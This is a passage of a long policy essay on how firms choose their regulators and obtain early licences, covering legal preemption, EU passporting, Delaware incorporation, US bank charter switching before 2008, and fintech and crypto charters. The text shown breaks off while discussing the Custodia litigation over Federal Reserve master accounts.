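# Early Licensing by a Chosen Regulator, from Fintech and Crypto to AI

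## How a company can choose its regulator, and why an early licence can last

An early licence is formal permission that a company obtains before governments have settled the rules for a new technology or which body will enforce them. Firms in banking, payments, cryptocurrency, betting markets, drones and telemedicine have sought such licences, and often had more than one authority to ask. A chosen regulator is the authority a company seeks out when several could claim to oversee it. The choice sometimes matters little because the other authorities go on applying their own rules, but one licence can also keep them out for years. Developers of artificial intelligence, for whom much of the law is still unwritten, now have preferences about who should oversee them.

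### Why there are several regulators to choose from

Legislatures create agencies to regulate the products of their day, such as banks, company shares, grain futures and aircraft. A new product can fall under two or three of these agencies at once. Bitcoin is the standard example. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) records a lawyer's advice to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that Bitcoin could count as a currency, a commodity and a security at the same time, that the regulators would fight over it, and that the investor's job was to "sneak through the fight".

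Regulators also overlap by territory. An American company may answer to a city, a state and a federal agency, and a service sold online has customers in places where the company has no office. The home regulator (the authority where the company holds its licence) and the host regulator (the authority where its customers are) can disagree about how much protection those customers need.

A licence gives its holder a defence against charges of operating without one. In some US states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony that carries a prison term, and Barry and Pollman report that this has made mobile-payment companies warier of testing the limits of the law. Fines are easier for companies to tolerate, and Uber for a time paid its drivers' fines in Paris. A licence also brings a known rulebook and a named supervisor, and the holder can show it to banks and investors. The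 public can gain too, because a licensed firm files reports and admits inspectors, while a firm that operates without permission may have no supervisor. Defenders of early licensing base their case on that difference. The choice of regulator is worth fighting over because the licence may also support an argument that no other regulator's rules apply.

### Preemption, the passport and deemed compliance

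Whether that argument succeeds depends on the law behind the licence. Three legal devices can do the work.

Under preemption, a higher level of government's law displaces a lower level's law. In the United States, Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, and courts can also infer preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides inferred preemption into field and conflict preemption. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state law. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. The obstacle argument is probably the most useful one for a company with an early federal licence. The company can claim that a state ban frustrates the federal scheme under which it holds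 the licence, even if Congress never thought about the technology.

How much a federal law displaces depends on whether it sets a floor, which is a minimum standard that lower governments may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. The public-health law group ChangeLab Solutions explains that the US Clean Water Act sets a floor, displacing state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and leaving stricter ones alone. Courts can also infer a ceiling. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, note that the Supreme Court has found state laws to be obstacles where Congress meant to create a uniform system or to cap regulation of a product. Drafters can also add sunset clauses, which repeal a provision automatically, and clauses that preserve lawsuits under state law (Duke University, 2022), so a company may escape a state's licensing rules and still be sued in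 its courts.

A passport is the right to operate across a group of countries or states on a licence from one of them. *Passporting and supervision of branches*, the European Banking Authority's guide for financial firms, explains that the home authority alone decides on an authorisation that is valid throughout the European Union. A bank with an Irish licence can then open a branch in Spain or serve Spanish customers from Dublin. It has to notify the authorities, but according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Passporting for Credit Institutions* it does not have to set up a subsidiary. According to CMS Law-Now's *Commission Communication on the Second Banking Directive* (1998), host countries had a "very limited" supervisory role and could hold a foreign bank only to those local rules that they could justify as serving the general good.

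A deemed-compliance rule treats a company as obeying one law because it has met another standard. For example, a state might accept a certificate from a federal agency or a private standards body as proof that a company satisfies the state's own safety law. The state then no longer checks compliance itself, but voters may hardly notice because the law hasn't been repealed or struck down in court.

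### What the devices are worth: an invented example

A hypothetical firm serves three states. Complying with their rules costs it $10 million a year in State A, $6 million in State B and $2 million in State C. Its total cost depends almost entirely on how the three sets of rules interact.

| Arrangement (invented figures, $ million a year) | State A | State B | State C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
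| Each state applies its own rules | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| A licence from State C is valid everywhere (passport) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One national standard replaces all state rules (ceiling) | – | – | – | 4 |
| A national minimum of 4 per state, which states may exceed (floor) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| State A alone accepts State C's licence (deemed compliance) | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Under a passport, the firm pays the smallest of the three figures. Under a floor, it pays the state's own cost or the national minimum in each state, whichever is higher. A floor would cost this firm $2 million a year more than the patchwork of state rules, so a national law can leave it worse off than having none. When a company asks for "a single national standard", it is asking for a ceiling.

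The passport saves a firm $16 million a year. If a court cancels the licence after three years, the firm has still saved $48 million before legal fees, so it may sensibly pursue a licence that it expects to lose. State C also benefits, because it could charge a $1 million licence fee and still be the cheapest option in the table, while any harm from its lighter rules would fall largely on residents of A and B. The figures don't show whether the $16 million was waste or protection. If State A's rules only repeat State C's with more paperwork, the passport harms nobody in State A. If the money pays for inspections that catch fraud, part of the firm's saving comes at the expense of customers there.

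### Three near relatives

Some companies enter a business knowing that the law stands in their way or is unclear, and plan from the outset to get it changed. Pollman and Barry (2017) call this regulatory entrepreneurship. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them wrote within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. A few weeks later Uber had a temporary permit, which its lobbyists had proposed. Uber got its permit at the end of a campaign, whereas an early licensee begins with a licence and accepts supervision from the start.

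The strategies sometimes overlap. Barry and Pollman observe that state and local regulation works well for these companies because they can start in the friendliest places and leave the hard ones for later. When Portland resisted Uber, the company opened in Vancouver, Washington, just across the river, and then in Portland's suburbs. This is close to venue shifting, taking a policy fight to a different government body that is more likely to agree, as drone companies did over local bans.

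Companies usually need no permission for regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business to exploit a gap or difference between laws while its economic substance stays the same. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, distinguishes two kinds. A company can exploit differences between places, as Facebook did when it moved responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to its US headquarters before the EU's new privacy law took effect. It can also exploit differences between legal categories. For example, the internet radio service Pandora bought a broadcast station to count as a different kind of company and pay lower music royalties.

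Pollman also asks why arbitrage is not far more common. Part of the answer is that laws come bundled with other things a company needs, such as investors and skilled staff, so moving for one favourable rule is often not worthwhile. A passport weakens this constraint because the company can take its licence in one country and keep many of its engineers, and all of its customers, in others.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. A regulator can be lenient without being captured, perhaps because its statute is narrow or because its staff sincerely think the technology is good, and a company can choose such a regulator. The economists Callander and Li (2024) use a formal model in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* to show that favouritism does not prove capture either.

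In the model, a regulator must decide whether to approve an innovation whose effects only the firms understand. New entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves, so each one recommends approval whenever it would win the resulting market, whether or not the innovation is good for society. The incumbent already profits from the existing market, so it recommends approval only if the innovation beats the status quo and the incumbent would win the new market. An honest regulator therefore learns little from the entrants' advice and ends up listening only to the incumbent. With more rivals, the incumbent is less likely to win, so it endorses good innovations less often.

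Callander and Li give the example of FM radio. In the 1930s the broadcaster RCA argued to the US communications regulator that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. The resulting restrictions held FM back for well over a decade. Their model applies to innovations that are hard to reverse and hard to try out on a small scale, so it fits some licensed products much better than others.

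### How an early licence hardens

The first company to get a licence soon becomes the incumbent, and its views may then have the influence that Callander and Li describe. This is one of several routes to lock-in, where an early arrangement becomes hard to change even for people who would now choose differently. The best-studied evidence comes from Delaware, whose company law governs most large American corporations. Incorporating there is much easier than getting a banking licence, but the habits that form around it are similar.

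The first licence can become the template for later rules. Officials drafting general rules tend to start from the document they already have, which describes the first licensee's business. But a prominent regulator's later text can apparently displace earlier ones. In the 1980s more than twenty states passed a new type of law against hostile takeovers before Delaware passed a milder version. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) finds that most of the states that adopted this type of law afterwards followed Delaware's version.

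The regulator also comes to depend on the company it licenses, which pays it fees, supplies much of what it knows about the technology, and has good reason to defend its territory against rival agencies. Delaware drew an average of 17 per cent of its tax revenue from incorporations between 1966 and 2000, by Romano's figures, and 20 per cent or more from 1992. An authority that relies on such revenue responds when companies threaten to leave. After several well-known companies moved to Texas and Nevada, Delaware's legislature passed a law in 2025, SB 21, that narrows the remedies open to shareholders. The state's Supreme Court upheld it in February 2026, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Companies have continued to leave, though lawyers saw no mass exodus. Anderson (2026), in *The race for corporate America*, counted 29 announced moves to Nevada and Texas by the middle of 2026, against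 36 in all of 2025.

Customers who come to depend on a product can use their votes to protect it. When New York's attorney general moved against fantasy-sports sites in 2015, DraftKings responded by citing its more than half a million customers in the state. In San Francisco the same year, Airbnb spent $8.4 million on a campaign that mobilised hosts and guests, and voters rejected new limits on short-term lets by ten points. Neither company owed its following to an early licence, and some of the support was clearly bought. But a licensed company can build the same following with less risk that an official will shut it down in the process.

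Courts may then defer to the existing arrangement because they respect the agency or don't want to strand customers and investors. This seems to be the least dependable support for an early licence. A judge who finds that the agency had no power to issue the licence can undo it in one ruling, and since 2024 the US Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Delay helps the company more reliably, because the company keeps growing while the case continues.

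Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, explains that Delaware's law is worth more to a company because investors, lawyers and judges already know it, and because many past decisions make it predictable. Rival states that copy the statute still lack these advantages. A study by Sarath Sanga, which Kahan reviews, attributes most of the growth in Delaware's share after legal changes in 1985 and 1986 to this effect and the rest to better law. Kahan thinks the two effects are hard to separate, because companies may have moved immediately, expecting others to follow.

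### The argument over Delaware

American lawyers have argued about whether it is good for companies to choose among regulators for longer in company law than in any other field. A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. In 2024, 66.7 per cent of Fortune 500 companies were incorporated in Delaware, according to *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three* (Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal, 2026).

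William Cary argued in 1974 that managers choose where to incorporate, so states compete to please managers in ways that harm shareholders. He called this a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that this argument left out the capital market. If a state's law lets managers enrich themselves, investors will pay less for shares in companies incorporated there. Those companies will find it more expensive to raise money. Some will go bankrupt or be taken over by a hostile bidder, and their managers will lose their jobs. Managers who foresee this will choose the law investors prefer, and states will compete to supply it.

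Romano defends Winter's side with evidence from share prices. Eight studies measured how companies' share prices changed around the announcement of a move to another state, and all found gains, averaging 1.28 per cent. Romano concedes that laws against hostile takeovers are evidence for the other side. These laws protect managers from losing their jobs and spread quickly from state to state, and the largest study, covering forty statutes in 26 states, found a small average loss of 0.4 per cent. But Romano adds that Delaware's statute was among the gentler ones. When Pennsylvania passed an especially harsh one, investors pressed companies to opt out and most of the listed ones did, which a bad national law would not have allowed.

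Kahan is not persuaded that the studies settle much. Shareholders have to approve a move, so it is unsurprising that the moves that go ahead tend to suit them. The studies also leave out companies that should have moved but did not. Kahan calls the evidence on the direction of the race "almost necessarily inconclusive", and suggests that the two camps are closer than they sound. Both accept that managers sometimes pick rules that protect themselves at some cost to the firm, and they may disagree mainly about how good a federal law would be. Evidence from the latest moves is also inconclusive. In the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026), shares in 47 companies fell by an average of 0.22 per cent on the day of the announcement, but individual results varied so much that the true average effect could easily be zero.

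Whether Romano's defence extends to licensing depends mainly on its premise that the costs and benefits of company law fall on managers and shareholders, with no significant spillover onto outsiders. Shareholders can vote on a move, and a buyer of shares can pay less if the law is poor. The user of a payment app or a trading platform has no vote on where the company takes its licence, and may learn which regulator was responsible only after the money has gone. Romano's general account of federalism supports the opposite conclusion here, since it predicts that states will do too much of anything whose cost they can export to people who live elsewhere. State C in the invented example is in that position. Winter's mechanism may still operate to some extent, because customers can avoid firms with a weak supervisor, and a regulator whose licensees keep collapsing will lose its appeal. But that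 depends on customers knowing and caring who the supervisor is, which varies a great deal between products.

### Four questions for every case

Because so much turns on circumstances, cases from different industries are only comparable if the same questions go to each of them.

1. What choice did the firm have? A company that picked one of five willing regulators did something different from a company that had only one door to knock on.
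2. What did the licence displace, and by which legal device? Sometimes it displaced strict rules that were already in force. Sometimes there was nothing there yet.
3. How long did the arrangement hold, and who ended it? It could be a court, a legislature, the chosen regulator itself, or the company's own failure.
4. How did users fare? Pollman, interviewed in The Regulatory Review's *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, separates this from whether the company got the legal change it wanted. A company can win its licence and leave its customers worse off, and the reverse is possible too.

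Counting well-known cases gives no reliable rate of success or harm, because they are not a random sample. Reporters and scholars tend to write about a licence when the company collapses or a state sues over it. They rarely write about a licence that worked for ten years without trouble, or an application that the regulator turned down at a first meeting. Accounts of companies that changed the law, by contrast, favour winners such as Uber and Airbnb, though Barry and Pollman do mention ResponsibleOhio, a group that spent over $20 million on a marijuana ballot measure and lost.

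## Banks that changed supervisor before the 2008 crisis

Publicity skews the evidence on American banks less than it does elsewhere, because examiners grade every bank on the same scale, including the thousands that never make the news. Banking rules in 2007 were old and mostly settled, so no bank was getting licensed before the law was written. But a bank could choose which regulator enforced the rules, and economists have measured how much banks benefited from that choice.

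### Two kinds of charter

A charter is a licence that creates a bank or trust company and determines which authority supervises it. Since 1863 an American bank has been able to get its charter from either a state or the federal government, under what is known as the dual banking system. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency. That agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. By choosing its charter and whether to join the Federal Reserve System, a bank "effectively selects its regulator", as Richard Rosen put it in *Switching primary federal regulators* (2005). Before the crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision also granted federal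 charters to savings banks, or thrifts, which specialise in home loans.

Most chartering authorities depend on fees from the banks they supervise. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, explains that fees from national banks fund almost all of the OCC's budget, and that most state departments charge fees too. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge commercial banks nothing for supervision. A bank doesn't need its current chartering authority's permission to leave, so a supervisor that presses a large bank hard can lose both the bank's fees and its own power over the bank. Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, complained in 1974 that agencies "are sometimes played off against one another".

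Defenders of the system argue that competition between supervisors trims unnecessary rules and lets banks leave an overbearing supervisor, and that state officials know local conditions better. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) sets out the arguments on both sides and notes that the legal differences between charters have shrunk. Many observers therefore think that banks now choose mainly on cost and on how accessible the supervisor seems.

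### Countrywide and the thrift office

Countrywide Financial, the country's largest mortgage lender, owned a national bank and answered to both the OCC and the Federal Reserve. It decided to turn the bank into a thrift. According to *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007), the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) approved the change on 5 March 2007, and the bank would carry on the same main business from the same premises. The OTS then supervised both the bank and its parent company.

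Countrywide said publicly, in National Mortgage News, that having a single primary regulator would be more efficient and leave it better placed to grow. Agarwal and colleagues cite the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, as finding that Countrywide moved because the OCC was looking harder at its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve disliked its option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. Both reasons may be true. HousingWire relayed a report that the thrift office required smaller capital reserves. The thrift office gained a large fee-payer. A newspaper investigation, *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008), called Countrywide "a lucrative catch" and reported that the office had promised more flexible oversight of its mortgage lending.

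The thrift office supervised Countrywide for about sixteen months, until Bank of America bought the ailing company in July 2008. House prices had peaked before the switch, and the thrift office's leniency cannot explain the loans that Countrywide had already made under stricter supervisors. Those supervisors also misjudged risks. *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, describes how the Federal Reserve and other regulators increasingly saw trouble coming in housing but expected the damage to stay contained.

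The stronger case against the thrift office comes from banks it already supervised. In 2008 the government seized three of the largest, including IndyMac and Washington Mutual. Washington Mutual's collapse was the biggest bank failure in US history. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the office's examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank and its subprime lender, Long Beach, between 2004 and 2008. The examiners repeatedly reported weak lending standards and poor appraisals.

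*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* records that the thrift office did not object when the bank adopted a riskier lending strategy, even though the office had noted that the bank lacked a robust plan for managing the risk. Higher-risk loans rose from at least 19 per cent of the bank's home loans in 2003 to more than 47 per cent in 2007. Investigators also blamed delays in corrective action on friction between the thrift office and the FDIC, which had a say because it insured the deposits.

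Washington Mutual is an example of how a lenient supervisor can behave, but one bank's failure cannot establish whether fees caused the leniency or whether another agency would have done better. Answering those questions would require comparing two supervisors at the same bank.

### The rotation study

To cut paperwork, Congress passed the Riegle Act in 1994, which led state and federal examiners to take turns examining state-chartered banks. A bank has one examination every 12 months, or every 18 if it is small. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation in a 2014 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

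Because banks choose their supervisors, an agency that gives worse grades than another may be stricter, or it may have weaker banks. Under the rotation, federal and state examiners take turns on a fixed schedule, regardless of the bank's condition. Over many cycles, a bank is no more likely to be in trouble in a federal year than in a state year, so a lasting difference in its grades must come from the examiners.

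The grade is called CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. It runs from 1 (no real concern) to 5 (extreme concern), so a higher number is worse. It affects what a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge or open branches. The economists in effect estimated

rating = bank's own average + effect of the calendar quarter + *g* × (1 if the examiner is federal, 0 if state) + error

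where *g* is the gap in strictness. Their main sample covered 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. All had a rating of 1 or 2 at their previous examination, because weaker banks leave the rotation.

The estimate of *g* was 0.095 points. That sounds tiny, but ratings seldom move, and it is about a third of the normal variation in a single bank's rating over time. Since a change is usually one whole grade, it is roughly as if one federal examination in ten ended a grade worse than a state one would have. The gap was widest for management, the component that leaves most to the examiner's judgement. Agarwal and colleagues also counted who made the changes:

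| Rating changes, 1996–2010 | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades, Federal Reserve members | 476 (73%) | 179 (27%) |
| Downgrades, other state banks | 3,189 (60%) | 2,102 (40%) |
| All downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| All upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Across the whole sample, federal examiners downgraded banks about 1.6 times as often as state examiners did, so the paper's summary slightly overstates the difference in describing it as almost twice as often. Ratings worsened during federal examiners' turns and partly recovered during state examiners' turns.

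When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks held slightly more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, but their lending grew at the same pace. Some banks began adjusting their books in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, so the true difference between turns is probably larger than the measured one.

Federal examiners might have been too harsh, rather than state examiners too lenient, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what was associated with the gap. The gap was about 40 per cent larger in states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. It was also larger where banks had been slower to repay their 2008 bailout money, and where the FDIC had sold failed banks' assets at steeper discounts. For individual banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap was associated with a 40 per cent higher chance of becoming a "problem bank".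 That last result is not fully independent of the gap, because a problem bank is defined as one rated 4 or 5, and federal examiners give more bad ratings. The economists concede that these links do not prove cause, and that the best number of failing banks is not zero.

Two findings count against the view that alternating light state examinations with thorough federal ones saves money and loses little. State examiners often reversed federal downgrades, so they were doing more than looking less closely. The gap between state and federal ratings also widened when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most need a thorough check. After alternation replaced examination by both authorities in every cycle, ratings became 0.08 points more lenient relative to those of similar national banks and thrifts.

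Fees may not fully explain why state examiners were more lenient. Local unemployment was the strongest predictor of their leniency, and a one-standard-deviation rise in it widened the gap between state and federal examiners by around 50 per cent. State examiners seem to have gone easy on banks partly to protect local jobs and credit. States that spent more on training examiners, or had more experienced ones, were closer to the federal standard. The evidence did not support the "revolving door" explanation, in which officials go easy on firms that might later hire them, since states whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were stricter. State examiners were most lenient towards large banks, which pay the most in fees, but large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so this result does not show whether fees were the reason.

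The study compares state examiners with those of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. It does not establish that the thrift office was laxer than the OCC, the comparison that matters for Countrywide, because the estimates for those two agencies were too imprecise when the economists added national banks and thrifts to the data. States with larger gaps between state and federal examiners attracted more new banks. Existing banks could not choose their examiner under the rotation, but this finding suggests that new banks considered the gaps when choosing a supervisor.

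### What happens to a bank's rating when it switches

Rezende compared banks that switched charters with banks that kept theirs. National banks with a rating of 3, the first grade that signals real concern, had about a one in three chance of an upgrade at the next examination if they kept their charter, and about two in three if they moved to a state charter. For state banks with the same rating, the chance was around a third if they stayed and a half if they moved to a national charter. Upgrades were more likely after a switch in either direction, so the difference cannot come simply from one side being more lenient than the other.

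Supervisors are supposed to turn away troubled banks, however, so the banks that switched may have been healthier to begin with. To avoid this bias, Rezende used differences in supervisors' fees. Actual fees depend partly on ratings, so Rezende calculated what each bank would pay each authority if banks differed only in size. New York's fees, for example, jump once a bank reaches $50 million in assets, which gives a bank just over that line a reason to consider leaving that has little to do with its safety. With this method too, switching improved ratings, raising the chance of a 1 or 2 to almost 100 per cent. Most banks hold one of those grades anyway, so the gain went mainly to the weaker minority.

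Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating. This fits Rezende's explanation that supervisors compete for banks by grading newcomers generously. If new supervisors had only been picking out the safest applicants, one would expect the banks that switched to fail less often. Colonial Bank, which changed supervisors three times, is the standard example. The OCC had rated it 2 in 2007 and was preparing a downgrade when it moved to a state charter in 2008. It failed the next year.

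Many switches look harmless, and a rule against all switching would block them too. Banks with the top rating of 1 were less likely to keep it if they switched, so they were hardly switching for the sake of their ratings. The Richmond Fed reported in 2019 that most charter changes since the crisis were by small community banks moving from national to state charters. It quoted the law professor Arthur Wilmarth, who thought these banks wanted a nearby supervisor who would answer the phone. Some banks switch for lower fees, and banks that operate in several states tend to prefer a national charter because it spares them from dealing with each state's regulator.

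### Section 612 and its first serious test

In July 2009, before Congress acted, the regulators' joint council, the FFIEC, said that charter conversions must not undermine current or prospective supervisory action. It told authorities to reject banks with serious enforcement actions pending and to leave a converting bank's rating in place. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform law after the crisis, went further and dissolved the thrift office. The OCC took over its thrifts, according to the OCC's history.

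Section 612 of the act bars a national bank from becoming a state bank, or a state bank from becoming a national one, while it is under a cease-and-desist order, another formal enforcement order, or a memorandum of understanding (a written promise to fix problems) on a significant matter. Lesser criticism does not trigger the ban, so it would not stop a bank in Colonial's position, with a downgrade on the way but no order or memorandum yet, though the 2009 guidance could still be an obstacle.

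As an exception, the new supervisor may accept the bank if the new supervisor sends the old one a plan for dealing with the problem, the old one does not object within 30 days, and the new one then carries out the plan. The old supervisor can therefore veto the move.

Congress has left both changes in place, but in 2026 a bank used the exception in a disputed case. United Texas Bank, a Dallas bank that serves stablecoin issuers and other crypto firms, had been under a joint cease-and-desist order from the Federal Reserve and the Texas Department of Banking since August 2024 over its controls against money laundering. The bank applied for a national charter in November 2025, and the OCC's *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026) approved the move on 15 May, after both old supervisors said they did not object. The OCC required the bank to accept a new order with "substantively similar" remedies within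 three business days of converting.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dissented, arguing that exceptions should be rare and need compelling reasons, and that this bank had offered none (Barr, 2026, *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr*). In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in August, Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that the agencies' 2012 guidance expected exceptions mainly for banks that had already substantially fixed their problems or had new owners or managers. She also wrote that the OCC's replacement order, issued in July, appeared to drop the original's separate requirements on corporate governance, including the make-up and qualifications of the board.

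The OCC can answer that it followed the statute exactly. The bank did not escape enforcement, and the supervisors who knew its problems best allowed it to switch. But if Warren has read the new order correctly, the bank had fewer obligations after the switch than before, which is what section 612 was meant to prevent. Warren asked the OCC to revoke the charter about two months after the conversion was complete.

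## Fintech and crypto firms seeking federal bank charters

Unlike United Texas Bank, which already had a charter and wanted a different supervisor, most payment and crypto companies start with no charter. A company that moves customers' money needs a money-transmitter licence in almost every US state, and each state has its own fees, capital requirements and examiners. Banks are generally exempt. For about a decade, fintech and crypto companies have looked for one charter that could replace up to fifty licences without bringing all the duties of an ordinary bank. They have tried New York, South Dakota, Wyoming and the OCC, and the terms varied widely.

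### State licences came first

In June 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services adopted the BitLicense, the first American licence made specifically for crypto. It covers any business that stores, exchanges or issues cryptocurrency for New Yorkers, wherever the business is based. Applicants paid $5,000, accepted rules on capital, cybersecurity and money laundering, and had to ask permission before launching a materially new product. Several firms, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers instead of applying. Circle received the first BitLicense in September 2015, followed by the payments company Ripple in 2016 and the exchange Coinbase in 2017. Circle later became a large issuer of stablecoins, tokens that the issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum of ordinary money, usually one dollar.

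A BitLicense gives its holder no rights outside New York, so some firms preferred a state trust charter, which creates a company that holds and manages property for other people. New York gave one to itBit, now called Paxos, in May 2015 and another to the exchange Gemini that October. A New York trust company doesn't need a BitLicense if the state's Department of Financial Services approves its crypto business. Many other states exempt trust companies from at least some of their money-transmitter rules, which makes it easier to operate there. South Dakota and Nevada also chartered crypto trust companies, so firms could choose their regulator.

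Customers fared very differently under these charters. In February 2023 New York ordered Paxos to stop issuing a stablecoin branded for the exchange Binance, but Paxos kept redeeming the tokens for a dollar each. A few months later Nevada put Prime Trust into receivership. Prime Trust had lost access to wallets that held customers' assets, and it owed customers about $85 million in ordinary money but held about $3 million. Two cases are too few to rank the states, but customers could learn little about their protection from the words "trust company" alone.

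### The fintech charter that no firm used

On 31 July 2018 the OCC announced that it would accept charter applications from fintech companies that lend money or handle payments but take no deposits. It relied on a 2003 regulation that, according to the OCC's *National Bank Chartering* (2026), lets a special-purpose bank operate if it performs at least one of three core functions: receiving deposits, paying checks or lending money. On the OCC's reading, a company that only made loans could be a national bank. Without deposits it would not need federal insurance, and its owners would avoid the Federal Reserve supervision that normally comes with owning a bank.

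State regulators began suing over the charter before the OCC offered it. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the regulators of all fifty states, sued in April 2017 and again in October 2018, according to its letter to the OCC (CSBS, 2026). New York's financial regulator also sued in both years. Judges dismissed the 2017 suits as premature because the OCC had not yet decided to issue any such charter.

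New York's second suit got further. In May 2019 a federal judge, Victor Marrero, held that the "business of banking" in the National Bank Act must include taking deposits, and in October he set aside the OCC's regulation for applicants that take none. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed that judgment in June 2021 without deciding what the statute means. New York had argued that it would lose the power to enforce its own laws, such as its limits on interest rates, and would lose fees from the firms it licensed. The court said neither harm could occur until the OCC chartered a firm that New York regulated, and no such firm had applied.

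The OCC had won, but still no firm applied. For three years, an applicant would have been paying for a charter that a court might void. Applicants also had no assurance of an account at the Federal Reserve, and without one they would still need a bank to move their money. Fintech companies could instead offer accounts and loans through a partner bank, relying on that bank's charter. By the time of the appeal ruling, the OCC also had a more cautious acting head, Michael Hsu.

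The lender Figure Technologies perhaps came closest. In November 2020 it applied for a national bank that would take only large, uninsured deposits. The state supervisors sued again, Figure changed its plan to include deposit insurance, and the supervisors dropped the case. Delay unusually favoured the states here, because no company had yet opened for business and no customers stood to lose anything.

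### Varo and the full bank charter

Varo, a company with a banking app, sought an ordinary national bank charter, which the fintech charter was meant to make unnecessary for firms like it. Varo had been serving customers through a partner, The Bancorp Bank. It applied for the charter in 2017, won the FDIC's approval for deposit insurance in February 2020 and received the charter that July. The process reportedly cost close to $100 million. The charter let Varo hold its customers' insured deposits itself and lend in every state at the interest rates its home state allows. It also subjected Varo to the full set of bank rules and its parent company to Federal Reserve supervision. Varo still lost money in the years that followed.

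There is a strong argument for Varo's choice from the customer's side, because a company with its own full charter keeps customer account records inside a supervised and insured bank. Synapse kept the records linking fintech apps to their partner banks, and its collapse in 2024 left more than 100,000 people unable to reach their money. The bankruptcy trustee estimated that between $65 million and $96 million was missing.

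Getting a full bank charter has also become much quicker. Augustus National Bank applied in December 2025, won the OCC's conditional approval in May 2026 and won the FDIC's approval for insurance on 4 August, less than eight months after applying, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC's Recent Charter Approvals Signal Momentum for Digital-Asset Bank Charters*. The lender Upstart and the fintech companies Nubank and Mercury also received conditional approvals for full banks in 2026. The argument that firms need a lighter charter because they cannot get an ordinary one is therefore weaker than it was in 2018.

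### Wyoming's charter and the Federal Reserve's accounts

A 2019 Wyoming law created the special-purpose depository institution, a type of bank meant to suit crypto firms and be safe without deposit insurance. It takes deposits but may not lend them out, and it must hold liquid assets worth at least as much as its deposits, so in principle it could repay every customer at once. Kraken received the first charter in September 2020, and Custodia, then called Avanti, received another the following month.

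However, Wyoming could not connect these banks to the national payment system. Banks settle payments with one another through master accounts at one of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks. A firm without a master account has to pay a bank that has one, and depends on that bank's willingness to keep serving it. Only firms with bank charters and a few other institutions are eligible for an account, and the Federal Reserve does not treat eligibility as enough. The Congressional Research Service explained in August 2026 that running the payment system gives the Federal Reserve no power to regulate the firms that use it, so the decision on access is its main protection.

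Since 2022 the Federal Reserve has sorted applicants for accounts into three tiers. Tier 1 covers federally insured institutions, which face the least scrutiny. Tier 2 covers uninsured institutions that a federal banking agency supervises, or whose parent company the Federal Reserve supervises. Tier 3 covers all other eligible institutions, including Wyoming's special-purpose banks. According to the Congressional Research Service, three Tier 3 applicants received an account between December 2022 and May 2026, and about half withdrew or were rejected. No Tier 2 applicant received one.

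Custodia applied for a Federal Reserve account in October 2020 and sued in June 2022 while it was still waiting for a decision. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City rejected the application in January 2023. Custodia relied on a 1980 law under which Federal Reserve services "shall be available" to banks outside the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve pointed to an older provision under which the Reserve Banks "may" accept deposits, which implies that they may also refuse them. A district judge sided with the Federal Reserve in March 2024, and the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Wyoming, did the same by two votes to one in October 2025. The dissenting judge thought the 1980 law gave eligible banks a right to an account.

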